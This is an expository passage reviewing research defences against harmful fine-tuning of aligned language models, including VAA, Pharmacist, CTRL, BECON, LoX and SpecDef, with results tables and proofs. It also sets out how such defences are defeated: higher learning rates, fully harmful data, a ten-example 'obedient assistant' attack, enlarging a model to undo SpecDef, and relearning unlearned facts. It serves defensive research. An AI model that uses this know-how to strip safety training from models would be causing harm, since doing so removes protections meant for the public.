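Vaccine, Booster and SEAM change the training objective but treat every alignment example alike. A provider can also change which examples the model learns from, or how often it practises each one. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, took this approach after finding that harmful fine-tuning makes a model forget some safe answers much more readily than others. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who developed SDD.)

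### Uneven forgetting

To measure forgetting, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on a customer's data and regularly tested it on the harmful prompts from its own alignment data. For each prompt that the model answered safely at first, they counted the later tests in which it answered unsafely. They call an example vulnerable if this count is above zero.

With SST2 as the customer's task, the model forgot about twice as many examples when 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful as it did with clean data. It forgot many of the same examples in all three runs. The forgotten examples also overlapped substantially between SST2, GSM8K and AG News, although each run used different harmful examples. Chen and colleagues measure overlap as the number of examples forgotten in all three runs divided by the number forgotten in the run with the fewest.

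Some overlap would occur by chance. If each run forgot a random 40% of the examples, 6.4% of all the examples would be on every list and the ratio would be 16%. Chen and colleagues don't compare their results with such a baseline. Their count of forgotten examples also misses any that the model never learned to answer safely.

The vulnerable examples were a minority of the alignment data, and the loss on them rose faster when the weights changed. Chen and colleagues think the two are connected. Because ordinary alignment minimizes the average loss, the larger group dominates training and the model learns the smaller group less securely.

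### The grouped objective

A provider doesn't know its customers' data in advance, so in Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) it first fine-tunes an ordinarily aligned model on substitute data, the public instruction set Alpaca with 10% harmful data mixed in. The provider records which alignment examples the model forgets, splits the examples into a vulnerable and a sturdy group, and then runs the real alignment with these groups.

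Let $f_i(w)$ be the alignment loss on group $i$. VAA replaces it with a loss that also measures how the group withstands a change in the weights:

$$F_i(w) = (1-\lambda) f_i(w) + \lambda f_i(w + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha \frac{\nabla f_i(w)}{\|\nabla f_i(w)\|}$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the worst-case weight change of length $\alpha$ from sharpness-aware minimization, calculated separately for each group. During training, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them when its weights change.

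VAA then looks for weights that do well on whichever group is currently worse:

$$\min_w \; \max_q \; \sum_i q_i F_i(w)$$

The probabilities $q_i$ add up to 1 and set how often training draws from each group. Instead of jumping to the worse group, they move towards it gradually:

$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{q_i e^{\eta_q F_i}}{\sum_j q_j e^{\eta_q F_j}}$$

An invented example shows how the probabilities shift. Suppose 400 of 2,000 alignment examples are vulnerable, so ordinary training draws one 20% of the time. VAA starts both groups at 50%. The model has learned both groups well, with losses of 0.2 on the vulnerable group and 0.1 on the sturdy one, but the perturbation raises these to 1.4 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined losses are 0.8 and 0.2. If $\eta_q = 1$, the new probability of drawing a vulnerable example is

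$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.8}}{0.5\,e^{0.8} + 0.5\,e^{0.2}} \approx 0.65$$

The table continues the example with invented losses.

| Update | Combined loss, vulnerable group | Combined loss, sturdy group | Probability of drawing a vulnerable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
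| 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.71 |

As training concentrates on the vulnerable group, that group's loss falls. By the fifth update the sturdy group has the higher loss, and the probability starts to move back. Chen and colleagues write that the two groups should ideally end up equally likely, but the rule doesn't push them toward that. When the losses are equal, as in the fourth update, the probabilities stay where they are.

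The real algorithm is noisier because it calculates the loss for only one randomly drawn group at each step. It divides that loss by the group's probability so a group doesn't gain an advantage just from being drawn more often. In the example, the first step would raise the vulnerable group's probability to 0.83 if it drew that group and lower it to 0.40 if it drew the sturdy one. With a small $\eta_q$, these jumps would be smaller and roughly average out.

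### What VAA achieved

Chen and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B with 2,000 examples, then fine-tuned it for five epochs on customer data that was 10% harmful. Both stages trained all the weights. The cost column shows the number of backward passes relative to ordinary alignment, because these take the most compute in training.

| | Harmful score, SST2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average | Average accuracy | Cost |
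|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 32.9 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 56.2 | 1 |
| Representation Noising | 27.9 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 34.7 | 32.9 | 54.3 | |
| Vaccine | 27.7 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 55.0 | 2 |
| Booster | 25.9 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 56.2 | 3 |
| VAA | 20.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 24.8 | 56.8 | 1.5 |

VAA had the lowest harmful score on every task and did not reduce average accuracy. Booster did much worse than in its own paper, perhaps because the alignment set was small, which also weakened Booster in the Antibody experiments.

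Much of VAA's advantage did not depend on harmful data. After training on clean SST2 data, the harmful score was 12.4 with VAA and 23.1 with ordinary alignment, a gap of 10.7 points. When 20% of the data was harmful, the scores were 25.3 and 38.8, a gap of 13.5 points.

Chen and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method and repeated the SST2 test.

| Version | Harmful score |
|---|---|
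| Full VAA | 20.0 |
| 10% of the examples swapped between groups | 21.1 |
| No groups | 26.4 |
| Fixed sampling that compensates for group size | 28.6 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3 |
| Sturdy group only | 34.0 |

The version without groups still achieved about half the improvement over ordinary alignment. Fixed sampling did no better than the version without groups, so the adaptive probabilities seem to matter more than training on the vulnerable examples more often. Differences of one or two points in this table could be due to chance.

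Alignment took less than an hour on four A100 GPUs. The figure of 1.5 is lower than Vaccine's because VAA rarely applies the perturbation early in training. However, it doesn't appear to include the grouping stage, which needs an ordinarily aligned model and a practice attack. A provider may be able to reuse the groups. When Chen and colleagues aligned Qwen2.5-7B with the groups they had found using Llama2, the harmful score after five epochs was 22.1 with VAA and 33.1 with ordinary alignment. Accuracy was 88.6% with VAA and 86.4% with ordinary alignment.

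An independent retest of VAA would be useful. Nguyen and colleagues describe it in their BECON paper but don't test it. They apply a similar idea to harmful data, giving more weight to examples whose loss changes most after a simulated harmful step.

### Pharmacist: keeping fewer safety examples

A provider could instead drop the alignment examples that help least. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, the group behind T-Vaccine, give each example a score $s_i$ and convert the scores into weights $\gamma_i$ that add up to 1. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, they look for scores that solve

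$$\min_s \; v\big(w^* - \alpha \nabla h(w^*)\big), \qquad w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_i \gamma_i \ell_i(w), \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The harmful loss $h$ is the loss on 200 harmful prompts with compliant answers, and $v$ is the loss on the same prompts with safe answers. The best scores weight the data so that a model trained on it still gives the safe answers after a simulated harmful fine-tuning step.

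Training a model to completion for every set of scores would be far too slow, so Pharmacist takes a single training step from a partly aligned model. Like Booster, it also ignores second derivatives. The update then raises $s_i$ roughly in proportion to

$$\gamma_i \, \nabla v(w')^{\top} \left( \nabla \ell_i - \sum_j \gamma_j \nabla \ell_j \right)$$

where $w'$ are the weights after the simulated harmful step. An example moves up the ranking if its gradient points more towards better safe answers than the average example's does.

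Liu and colleagues used the scores to choose 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples. They aligned Llama2-7B on the full set, a random 5,000 or the chosen 5,000, and then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K with 10% harmful data.

| | Harmful score, full set | Random | Pharmacist | Accuracy, full set | Random | Pharmacist | Alignment hours, full set | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 62.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
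| Representation Noising | 67.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| Booster | 61.4 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| Vaccine | 52.0 | 57.3 | 53.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| T-Vaccine | 54.6 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Compared with training on the full set, training on the examples Pharmacist selected slightly improved Representation Noising and T-Vaccine and slightly weakened Booster and Vaccine. It cut alignment time by about 57%, but so did choosing examples at random. The benefit of choosing carefully is therefore the improvement over random selection, which averaged 2.4 points lower on harmful score and 1.5 points higher on accuracy.

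That benefit may not be reliable. With five other sizes of simulated harmful step, including zero, harmful scores for ordinary alignment ranged from 63.9 to 66.3, and three of the five were worse than random selection. Liu and colleagues also tried four other batch sizes for the single training step, and three were worse than random selection. On Qwen2.5-7B, Pharmacist scored 57.6, compared with 61.6 for random selection and 54.1 for the full set, and had the lowest accuracy of the three.

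Choosing the examples takes 3.87 hours. A provider makes up this time on the first alignment run with Booster or Representation Noising, but only on the third with ordinary alignment. Liu and colleagues suggest reusing the chosen data for other models, though they repeated the selection for each model in their tests on Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The paper's most useful result may be that replacing assorted mild replies with consistent refusals helped far more than any method of selecting examples. Liu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with the 5,018 refusals that Rosati's team had prepared. After training on clean customer data, the ordinarily aligned model had a harmful score of 2.3, compared with 57.5 when it was aligned on the full BeaverTails set. Averaged over harmful ratios from zero to 30%, the scores were 25.9 and 62.1. This strongly supports the explanation that the large gap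 between the Vaccine and Booster baselines came from using different kinds of safe answers. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) similarly identifies refusals, along with a wide range of topics, as important when a provider mixes safety examples into the customer's data.

### CTRL: rewriting ordinary text

An earlier method, CTRL, rewrites ordinary answers to lower their perplexity while keeping them readable and helpful. *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the Pharmacist one) introduced it after finding that safety-trained models gave safe answers a lower perplexity than harmful ones, meaning that the safe answers were more predictable to the models. The researchers hoped that low-perplexity text would strengthen a model's tendency to give safe answers, even when the text had nothing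 to do with safety.

They rewrote a quarter of a 2,000-example dataset, trained four models on it, and then fine-tuned each on 50 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers fell from 95.2% to 43.1% for Llama-3-8B, from 97.9% to 56.3% for Llama2-7B, from 100% to 63.7% for Vicuna-7B and from 100% to 83.5% for ChatGLM-6B. They had answers rated for helpfulness rather than measuring task accuracy, and Llama-3-8B's rating rose from 3.53 to 3.88 out of 5. The defence failed against larger harmful datasets. The rewriting also takes a lot of computation, with 325 versions of each answer generated over five rounds. Each round uses 25 combinations of sampling settings, and the three best versions go on to the next.

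A few months later, the same lead authors reversed the idea in *Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024), rewriting text to raise its perplexity while adding safety-conscious phrases. Applying this before an attack raised Llama-3-8B's share of safe answers from 15.2% to only 44.6%, compared with 91.7% when it was used as a repair afterwards. Combining all the stages gave 99.2%, which fell to 52.6% without the safety phrases. The wording therefore seems to matter more than perplexity, which would explain how two methods that push perplexity in opposite directions could both help.

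### Does vulnerability carry over to other attacks?

VAA relies on a practice attack to predict which examples a real attack will damage. There is fairly good evidence that this works across customers' tasks, since groups found with Alpaca helped on four other tasks and on a second model. However, all the attacks used harmful data from BeaverTails, which also supplied the alignment prompts. Chen and colleagues kept the harmful examples used for grouping separate from those used in the attacks, but did not test harmful data from another source.

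Some indirect evidence suggests that certain topics are generally fragile. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on reasoning and medical tasks. Both models gave many of their harmful answers in the same two of the 11 HEx-PHI categories, one of which was fraud and deception. But the fine-tuning datasets were not harmful, and finding the same fragile categories doesn't establish that the same individual examples are fragile.

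Other evidence suggests that the best safety examples depend on the later fine-tuning data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) aligned Llama2-7B with either the 5,000 safety examples most similar to that data or the 5,000 least similar. The dissimilar set gave a lower harmful score after training on Alpaca (39.7 compared with 44.7), but a slightly higher one after training on 100 harmful examples (69.7 compared with 67.0). When Liu and colleagues tested this selection rule against Pharmacist on BeaverTails, the rule had an average harmful score of 76.7, much worse than the 65.1 from choosing at random.

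VAA should still offer some protection if a new kind of attack makes the model forget different safety examples. Swapping a tenth of the examples between groups worsened its results by only about one point, and if the groups had no predictive value, VAA would probably perform about as well as the version without groups. Researchers could repeat the practice attack with harmful data from AdvBench or HEx-PHI and check whether the model forgets the same examples more often than expected by chance.

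## Condition numbers and SpecDef: slowing harmful training by reshaping the weights

Choosing better safety examples changes what a model learns during alignment. A developer can also try to reshape the loss surface, or edit the weights directly, so that each step of harmful training makes little progress. Optimization theory links the surface's shape to the speed of gradient descent, so some of these methods come with theorems, including one that shows a limit of the approach.

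### Why curvature limits speed

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. In this invented example there are two weights, and the loss is lowest when both are zero:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1000\,a^2 + b^2\right)$$

The curvature is 1,000 along $a$ and 1 along $b$, so the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 1,000. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $a$ by $1 - 1000\eta$ and $b$ by $1 - \eta$. At any learning rate above 0.002, $a$ overshoots zero by more each step and training diverges. At 0.001, $a$ reaches zero in one step, but $b$ shrinks by only 0.1% per step. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, and the flattest direction then determines how long training takes.

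At that learning rate, the error in the flattest direction shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/\kappa$ per step. A hundredfold reduction takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{-\ln(1 - 1/\kappa)} \approx 4.6\,\kappa$$

steps. That is 44 steps when $\kappa$ is 10 (the approximation gives 46) and about 4,600 when $\kappa$ is 1,000.

### Immunization by condition number

Zheng and colleagues worked out how a defender could use this in their linear case, where the attacker trains only a linear classifier. The defender's fixed features are the inputs multiplied by a matrix $\theta$. If the rows of $X$ are a task's inputs, the curvature matrix for that task is

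$$H = \theta^{\top} X^{\top} X \theta$$

Condition numbers are awkward to optimize directly, so the method chooses $\theta$ with two regularizers, one to raise the harmful task's number and one to lower the original task's. If $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvatures in $H$, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average of all the squared curvatures, they are

$$R_{\text{well}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2}$$

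The defender simultaneously minimizes $R_{\text{well}}$ for the original task, $R_{\text{ill}}$ for the harmful task, and the ordinary loss on the original task. $R_{\text{well}}$ is zero when all the curvatures are equal. $R_{\text{ill}}$ falls as the gap between the smallest curvature and the rest grows. It is 0.5 for curvatures of 3 and 1, and 0.04 for curvatures of 10 and 1.

Zheng and colleagues proved that a small enough gradient step on $R_{\text{ill}}$ always raises the harmful task's condition number, provided that only one direction has the smallest curvature. This guarantee rules out steps that reduce $R_{\text{ill}}$ without changing the condition number, as doubling every curvature would. A matching result holds for $R_{\text{well}}$ and the original task. But each guarantee covers only one regularizer by itself, and the actual algorithm adds both regularizers' gradients to that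 of the ordinary loss. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold for this combined gradient.

The experiments used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. In the first, the original task was to predict the size of a house's plot, and the "harmful" task was to predict the house's price. The table shows how much each condition number changed relative to its value for the raw inputs (the first two rows) or the original network (the other rows).

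| Test | "Harmful" task | Original task |
|---|---|---|
| House data, linear model | × 18.9 | × 0.05 |
| Handwritten digits, linear model | × 6.3 | × 0.15 |
| Photos of cars, ResNet18 | × 2.4 | × 0.70 |
| Photos of cars, vision transformer | × 7.9 | × 0.32 |

The second regularizer was essential. Using $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone on the house data raised the harmful task's condition number 90-fold, but also raised the original task's 72-fold. The full method raised the harmful task's condition number and lowered the original task's even in the two image networks, which are not linear. It reduced ResNet18's accuracy on its original task from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the vision transformer's accuracy rose by a point.

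None of these experiments involved a language model, and the theory doesn't extend to one. Someone fine-tuning a language model can change the features as well as the final layer, so the defender no longer controls $\theta$. The curvature also changes during training, whereas in the linear case it is constant. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which adjusts the step for each weight and so partly compensates for uneven curvature. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method to Llama2-7B, its harmful scores were slightly worse than those of ordinary alignment.

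### Why a large condition number is not enough

Nguyen and colleagues think the argument has a problem even for linear models, before it is extended to language models. The classical result guarantees only a minimum rate at which the error shrinks. A large condition number lowers that minimum, but training can still go much faster.

In the two-weight example, the loss at $a = b = 1$ is 500.5. One step at a learning rate of 0.001 cuts it by 99.9%, to 0.5, even though the condition number is 1,000. Nearly all of the loss came from the steep direction, which training fixes first. Starting from $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the same step barely changes the loss. The condition number is the same at both starting points, but the gradient is about 1,000 times as long at the first.

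Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked for a limit in the other direction, on how fast harmful training could possibly succeed. If $h^*$ is the lowest harmful loss that training can reach, then for very small learning rates

$$h(w_{t+1}) - h^* \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t+1}\left(h(w_0) - h^*\right) - \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_i \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t-i}\|\nabla h(w_i)\|^2$$

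The left side is how much the attacker still has to learn. A defender needs both a large $\kappa$, which keeps the first term on the right high, and small harmful gradients, which keep the subtracted term low. The paper calls a region with small harmful gradients a plateau.

The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that each step uses the whole dataset, and neither is true of language-model training. The sum also includes the gradient at every step of the attack, but a defender can only flatten the loss around the released weights. So the bound is best read as a reason to try combining the two goals.

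### BECON

Their method, BECON, minimizes

$$f(w) + \lambda_1 P(w) + \lambda_2 \min_k \|g_k\|^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \|g_k\|^2$$

where $f$ is the alignment loss. The plateau term, $P$, is nearly the same as Booster's regularizer, with extra weight on the harmful examples whose loss falls most after a simulated step.

The last two terms stand in for the condition number, which takes far too much computation to calculate for a language model. BECON splits each batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups and calculates the average gradient $g_k$ of each group. A standard approximation builds the curvature matrix from such gradients. In that approximation, the length of the longest gradient gives a lower bound on the largest curvature, and the length of the shortest gives an upper bound on the smallest curvature. Lengthening the longest gradient and shortening the shortest should therefore raise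 the condition number. Optimizing the lengths requires second derivatives, which BECON estimates from differences between gradients, as SEAM does.

These are loose substitutes, and the last term works against the plateau term because it makes some harmful gradients larger. Nguyen and colleagues did check the effect on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. In the one adaptor they measured, the largest curvature rose and the smallest fell, as intended.

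Experiments that remove parts of the method give mixed evidence for the theory. The table shows harmful scores for Llama2-7B after training on customer data that was 20% harmful.

| Customer's task | Ordinary alignment | Condition-number terms only | Plateau term only | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 36.3 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| AG News | 34.6 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GSM8K | 23.9 | 20.1 | 8.9 | 3.7 |

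(Another test in the same paper gives 10.4 for the plateau term alone on GSM8K.)

The GSM8K result fits the claim that the condition-number terms are not enough without the plateau term. On the other two tasks, the condition-number terms did nearly as well alone, and on Qwen3-4B they beat the full method on GSM8K, scoring 3.1 compared with 4.8 (lower is better). The results on Gemma2-9B favour the combination more, particularly on AG News, where adding the plateau term cut the score from 14.2 to 4.2.

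BECON is a better defence for a fine-tuning service than Booster. It had the lower harmful score in eight of nine comparisons. The largest gains were on Gemma2-9B, where Booster is weakest. There, BECON scored 16.2 on SST2, compared with 28.5 for Booster, and 8.2 on GSM8K, compared with 22.1. When a quarter of the GSM8K data was harmful, Llama2-7B scored 7.1 with BECON, 13.5 with Booster and 27.9 with ordinary alignment. BECON also protected against PureBad, a harmful dataset it had not used. When 10% of the customer's data came from PureBad, the harmful score on SST2 was 2.7 with BECON and 15.8 with ordinary alignment.

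BECON loses its advantage over Booster when all the data is harmful. It scored 3.4 after 10 epochs, 27.5 after 20 and 50.2 after 50, each slightly worse than Booster. Raising the attacker's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 raised BECON's score from 1.0 to 34.3. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, as their bound predicts. BECON also reduced the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%.

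### LoX: exaggerating the safety update

All of this happens during alignment, so a provider that has already aligned its model would have to train it again. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this retraining by editing the finished weights. Its method, Low-Rank Extrapolation, needs only copies of the model from before and after alignment.

For each weight matrix, let $\Delta W$ be the change that alignment made. A singular value decomposition splits this change into simple patterns, ordered by strength:

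$$\Delta W = \sum_i s_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$$

Each pattern is a matrix of rank 1, and its strength $s_i$ is called a singular value. LoX adds an extra dose of the $k$ strongest patterns:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Perin and colleagues chose $k$ by finding the smallest number of patterns they could add to the unaligned model to make it about as safe as the aligned one. For their main Llama2-7B model, six were enough. With $\alpha = 1.25$, those six patterns become 2.25 times as strong as they were after alignment, and everything else stays the same.

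They chose this approach after finding that fine-tuning on GSM8K reduced the share of the total weight change that lay along the strongest patterns. The reduction tended to be larger in models that lost more safety. This is a correlation across four versions of one model, so the results with LoX are better evidence.

The team aligned the models with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered after fine-tuning, without and with LoX. The last column gives the results of fine-tuning on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant, an attack that also got past Representation Noising.

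| Model and number of alignment examples | GSM8K | Alpaca | Obedient assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, 65,600 | 11 → 0 | 32 → 9 | 84 → 42 |
| Llama2-7B, 22,500 | 47 → 13 | 69 → 56 | 69 → 81 |
| Mistral-7B, 65,600 | 22 → 10 | 69 → 66 | 37 → 3 |
| Mistral-7B, 22,500 | 12 → 10 | 80 → 77 | 48 → 16 |

LoX worked best when the first model was trained on PureBad, cutting the figure from 63% to 9%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by about a point at most. But LoX did little for Mistral-7B after training on Alpaca, and it made the less thoroughly aligned Llama2 model more vulnerable to the obedient-assistant attack. LoX exaggerates the safety update, so it presumably depends on that update being good. It also stopped helping on GSM8K when the learning rate rose to 0.0001. Raising $\alpha$ doesn't solve these problems, because too large a value makes the model produce nonsense, and the team had to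 reduce it to 0.5 for one of the Mistral models.

Perin and colleagues attribute the results to flatness. They moved the weights of the Llama2 model in two directions, the one LoX uses and the average direction of fine-tuning, and measured how many harmful prompts the model answered at each point. The aligned model was in a narrow safe region, and a short move in the fine-tuning direction took it out. LoX moved it to a wide region where the answers stayed safe. This flatness is in the model's behaviour, whereas Booster and BECON aim for a flat harmful loss. The measurements also can't separate flatness from distance, because a model further from the boundary of the safe region would stay safe after the same move whether or not the region was flat.

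### SpecDef: making the weights too steep to train

SpecDef (Spectral Deformation) also edits singular values after training, but for nearly the opposite purpose. Rosati and colleagues want to make the loss around the released weights so steep that further training diverges at any practical learning rate.

They first had to connect curvature, which is hard to measure in a large model, to the weights, which anyone can inspect. The singular values of a weight matrix are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. In a deep network, some blocks of the curvature matrix are products $ABC$, in which $B$ is one of the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues proved that the largest curvature is then at least

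$$\sigma_{\max} \ge s_A \, s_{\max}(B) \, s_C \cos\theta_1 \cos\theta_2$$

where $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of the other two matrices and the angles measure how well the directions that the matrices stretch line up. Unless one of the angles is a right angle, raising the largest singular value of $B$ raises this floor in proportion. In a small test network, raising it from 1 to 1,000 increased the largest curvature from 1.5 to 580, and the formula gave a floor of 309. The proof assumes that the model is still far from fitting the attacker's data. Close to a good fit, another part of the curvature can offset the effect.

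SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, and compensates elsewhere so that the model's outputs don't change. For example, a model might have two weights, $u = v = 1$, and output $uv$, with training minimizing $\frac{1}{2}(uv - y)^2$ for some target $y$. The curvature of this loss along $u$ is $v^2 = 1$. If $v$ is made 1,000 times larger and $u$ 1,000 times smaller, the output is still 1, but the curvature along $u$ becomes a million, and gradient descent diverges at any learning rate above 0.000002.

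The argument has a gap, because steepness alone does not make training slow. In this example, $u$ alone would fit the target in a single step at a learning rate of 0.000001. SpecDef relies on the fact that, in practice, large models usually fail to learn anything at learning rates below about 0.000001. The defence works if it forces the attacker below that rate.

The edit takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's 20-billion-weight open model. It hardly changes the model's abilities, since no benchmark score moved by more than a point even when $\alpha$ was a billion. But Rosati and colleagues found that the edited model's calculations became unstable as soon as its weights were quantized (stored less precisely) or simply rescaled. The table shows what happened when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails. Each cell gives the number of steps before the model either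 passed 60% on their measure of harmfulness or broke down, followed by its harmfulness at that point. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 293 steps, 62% | 63 steps, 65% | 40 steps, 75% |
| 1,000 | 33 steps, 67% | 13 steps, 62% | 10 steps, 25% |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, 62% | 10 steps, 27% | 10 steps, 16% |
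| 1,000,000 | 10 steps, 4% | 10 steps, 3% | 10 steps, 3% |

Every run with a multiplier of a million ended in breakdown, but smaller multipliers could make the attack faster. At the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the number of steps from 293 to 33, because the gradients were larger but training was still stable. With gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 1,000 likewise cut an attack from 580 steps to 16, while 10,000 broke the model. A developer who set the multiplier too low could therefore release a model that is easier to attack than the original.

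The necessary multiplier also depends on the attack. A multiplier of only 10,000 was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to resist relearning dangerous biology that another method had suppressed. All 15 training runs, across five learning rates, broke down while accuracy was still close to guessing. SpecDef also worked in the image generator Stable Diffusion. After training meant to restore the model's ability to produce nudity, none of its 205 test images contained nudity, compared with about 119 without a defence.

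Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions could restore trainability by steepening only the directions that matter for harmful data, an approach similar to Zheng and colleagues'.

### The limit on controlling the speed of training

The same paper proves that an attacker who understands the defence can defeat it. If the defender has raised the largest singular value to $M$, the attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ without changing what the model does by making the model about $k$ times as large.

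This trade favours the attacker, because the model size the attacker needs grows only linearly as the defender's multiplier $M$ grows exponentially. Suppose $M$ is a million. Doubling the size of the model reduces the multiplier to 1,000, tripling the size reduces it to 100, and a model six times as large reduces it to 10. If the defender squares $M$ to a trillion, the attacker needs a model 12 times as large, instead of six, to reduce the multiplier to 10.

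Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a small model whose refusals disappear within 10 steps of harmful training without a defence. They applied SpecDef to all its layers, which roughly doubled its size. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 then required a model about four times as large again, rising to about six times for a multiplier of a million and ten times for 10 million. At 10 million, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases are trivial for a model this small, but a tenfold increase in a model with hundreds of billions of weights would stop most hobbyists, though not a government.

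A second theorem is meant to show that the defender has no better way to raise the curvature of the loss. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify signals much and have bounded derivatives. Under these assumptions, a defender can raise the curvature without limit, while leaving the model's outputs unchanged, only through the weight matrices, where the first theorem applies. Both theorems are for simple feed-forward networks, and extending them to transformers requires further technical assumptions.

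Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that the limit applies to any defence for open models that works by maximizing the time harmful training takes. Such defences would include immunization by condition number and BECON's curvature terms. They think defences that flatten the loss are even easier to defeat, because a flatter loss allows a higher learning rate.

The conclusion goes further than the theorems, which cover only edits that leave the model's outputs unchanged. Booster, BECON and the method of Zheng and colleagues all retrain the model and change its outputs. A defender could also try to move the weights further from a harmful solution, or into a region from which gradient descent can't escape. Rosati and colleagues dismiss these options by citing earlier theory and failed attempts, which are reasonable evidence but don't prove the options impossible.

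The limit also matters less for a fine-tuning service, where customers can't edit the weights. A defence that slowed only harmful training could still be useful there. Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish safety, which for them includes preventing accidental misuse, from security against a determined adversary. They think controlling the speed of training can help with safety, but they rule it out as a guarantee of security.

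## Removing information or obstructing training

SpecDef hinders harmful training but leaves the model's knowledge intact, so an attacker who has the resources for a larger model can get around the defence and recover that knowledge. If the model lacked the knowledge, the attacker would also have to find data that contained it. Defences applied before release obstruct training, remove knowledge, or do both, and a method's stated aim does not reliably indicate which.

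### What counts as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. Their example is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could work out from general knowledge. A defence has removed the answer if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the other year been correct. If $Y$ is the answer and $w^*$ the weights after the defence, the condition is

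$$I(w^*; Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. If both years were equally likely beforehand, a model that reliably gives the right one holds 1 bit of information about it. After removal it holds none, and the attacker's data must supply the missing bit.

After obstruction, $I(w^*; Y)$ is still above zero, which means the weights still contain information about the answer. The defender makes harmful training slow, or makes it damage the model. The attacker's data only has to overcome that obstacle and doesn't need to contain the answer.

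This condition is stricter than the one in *Representation Noising*, which concerns the information in a model's activations when it processes harmful text. The model's weights might contain a fact that doesn't appear in those activations.

### Recovering answers that the attack data lacks

The most direct way to tell the strategies apart is to retrain a defended model on some of the missing facts and test it on others. Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the dates of twentieth-century events. They then retrained the model on 628 of these facts and tested it on another 157. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so any recovery on the 157 facts must come from information still in the weights.

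The three unlearning methods tested were raising the loss on the facts, scrambling the model's activations, and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining the model on some of them restored accuracy on the rest to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. In one test, strong scrambling reduced accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep to 25%, about the level of guessing. Retraining still recovered many of the dates the model was meant to forget, so even this much damage had not removed them.

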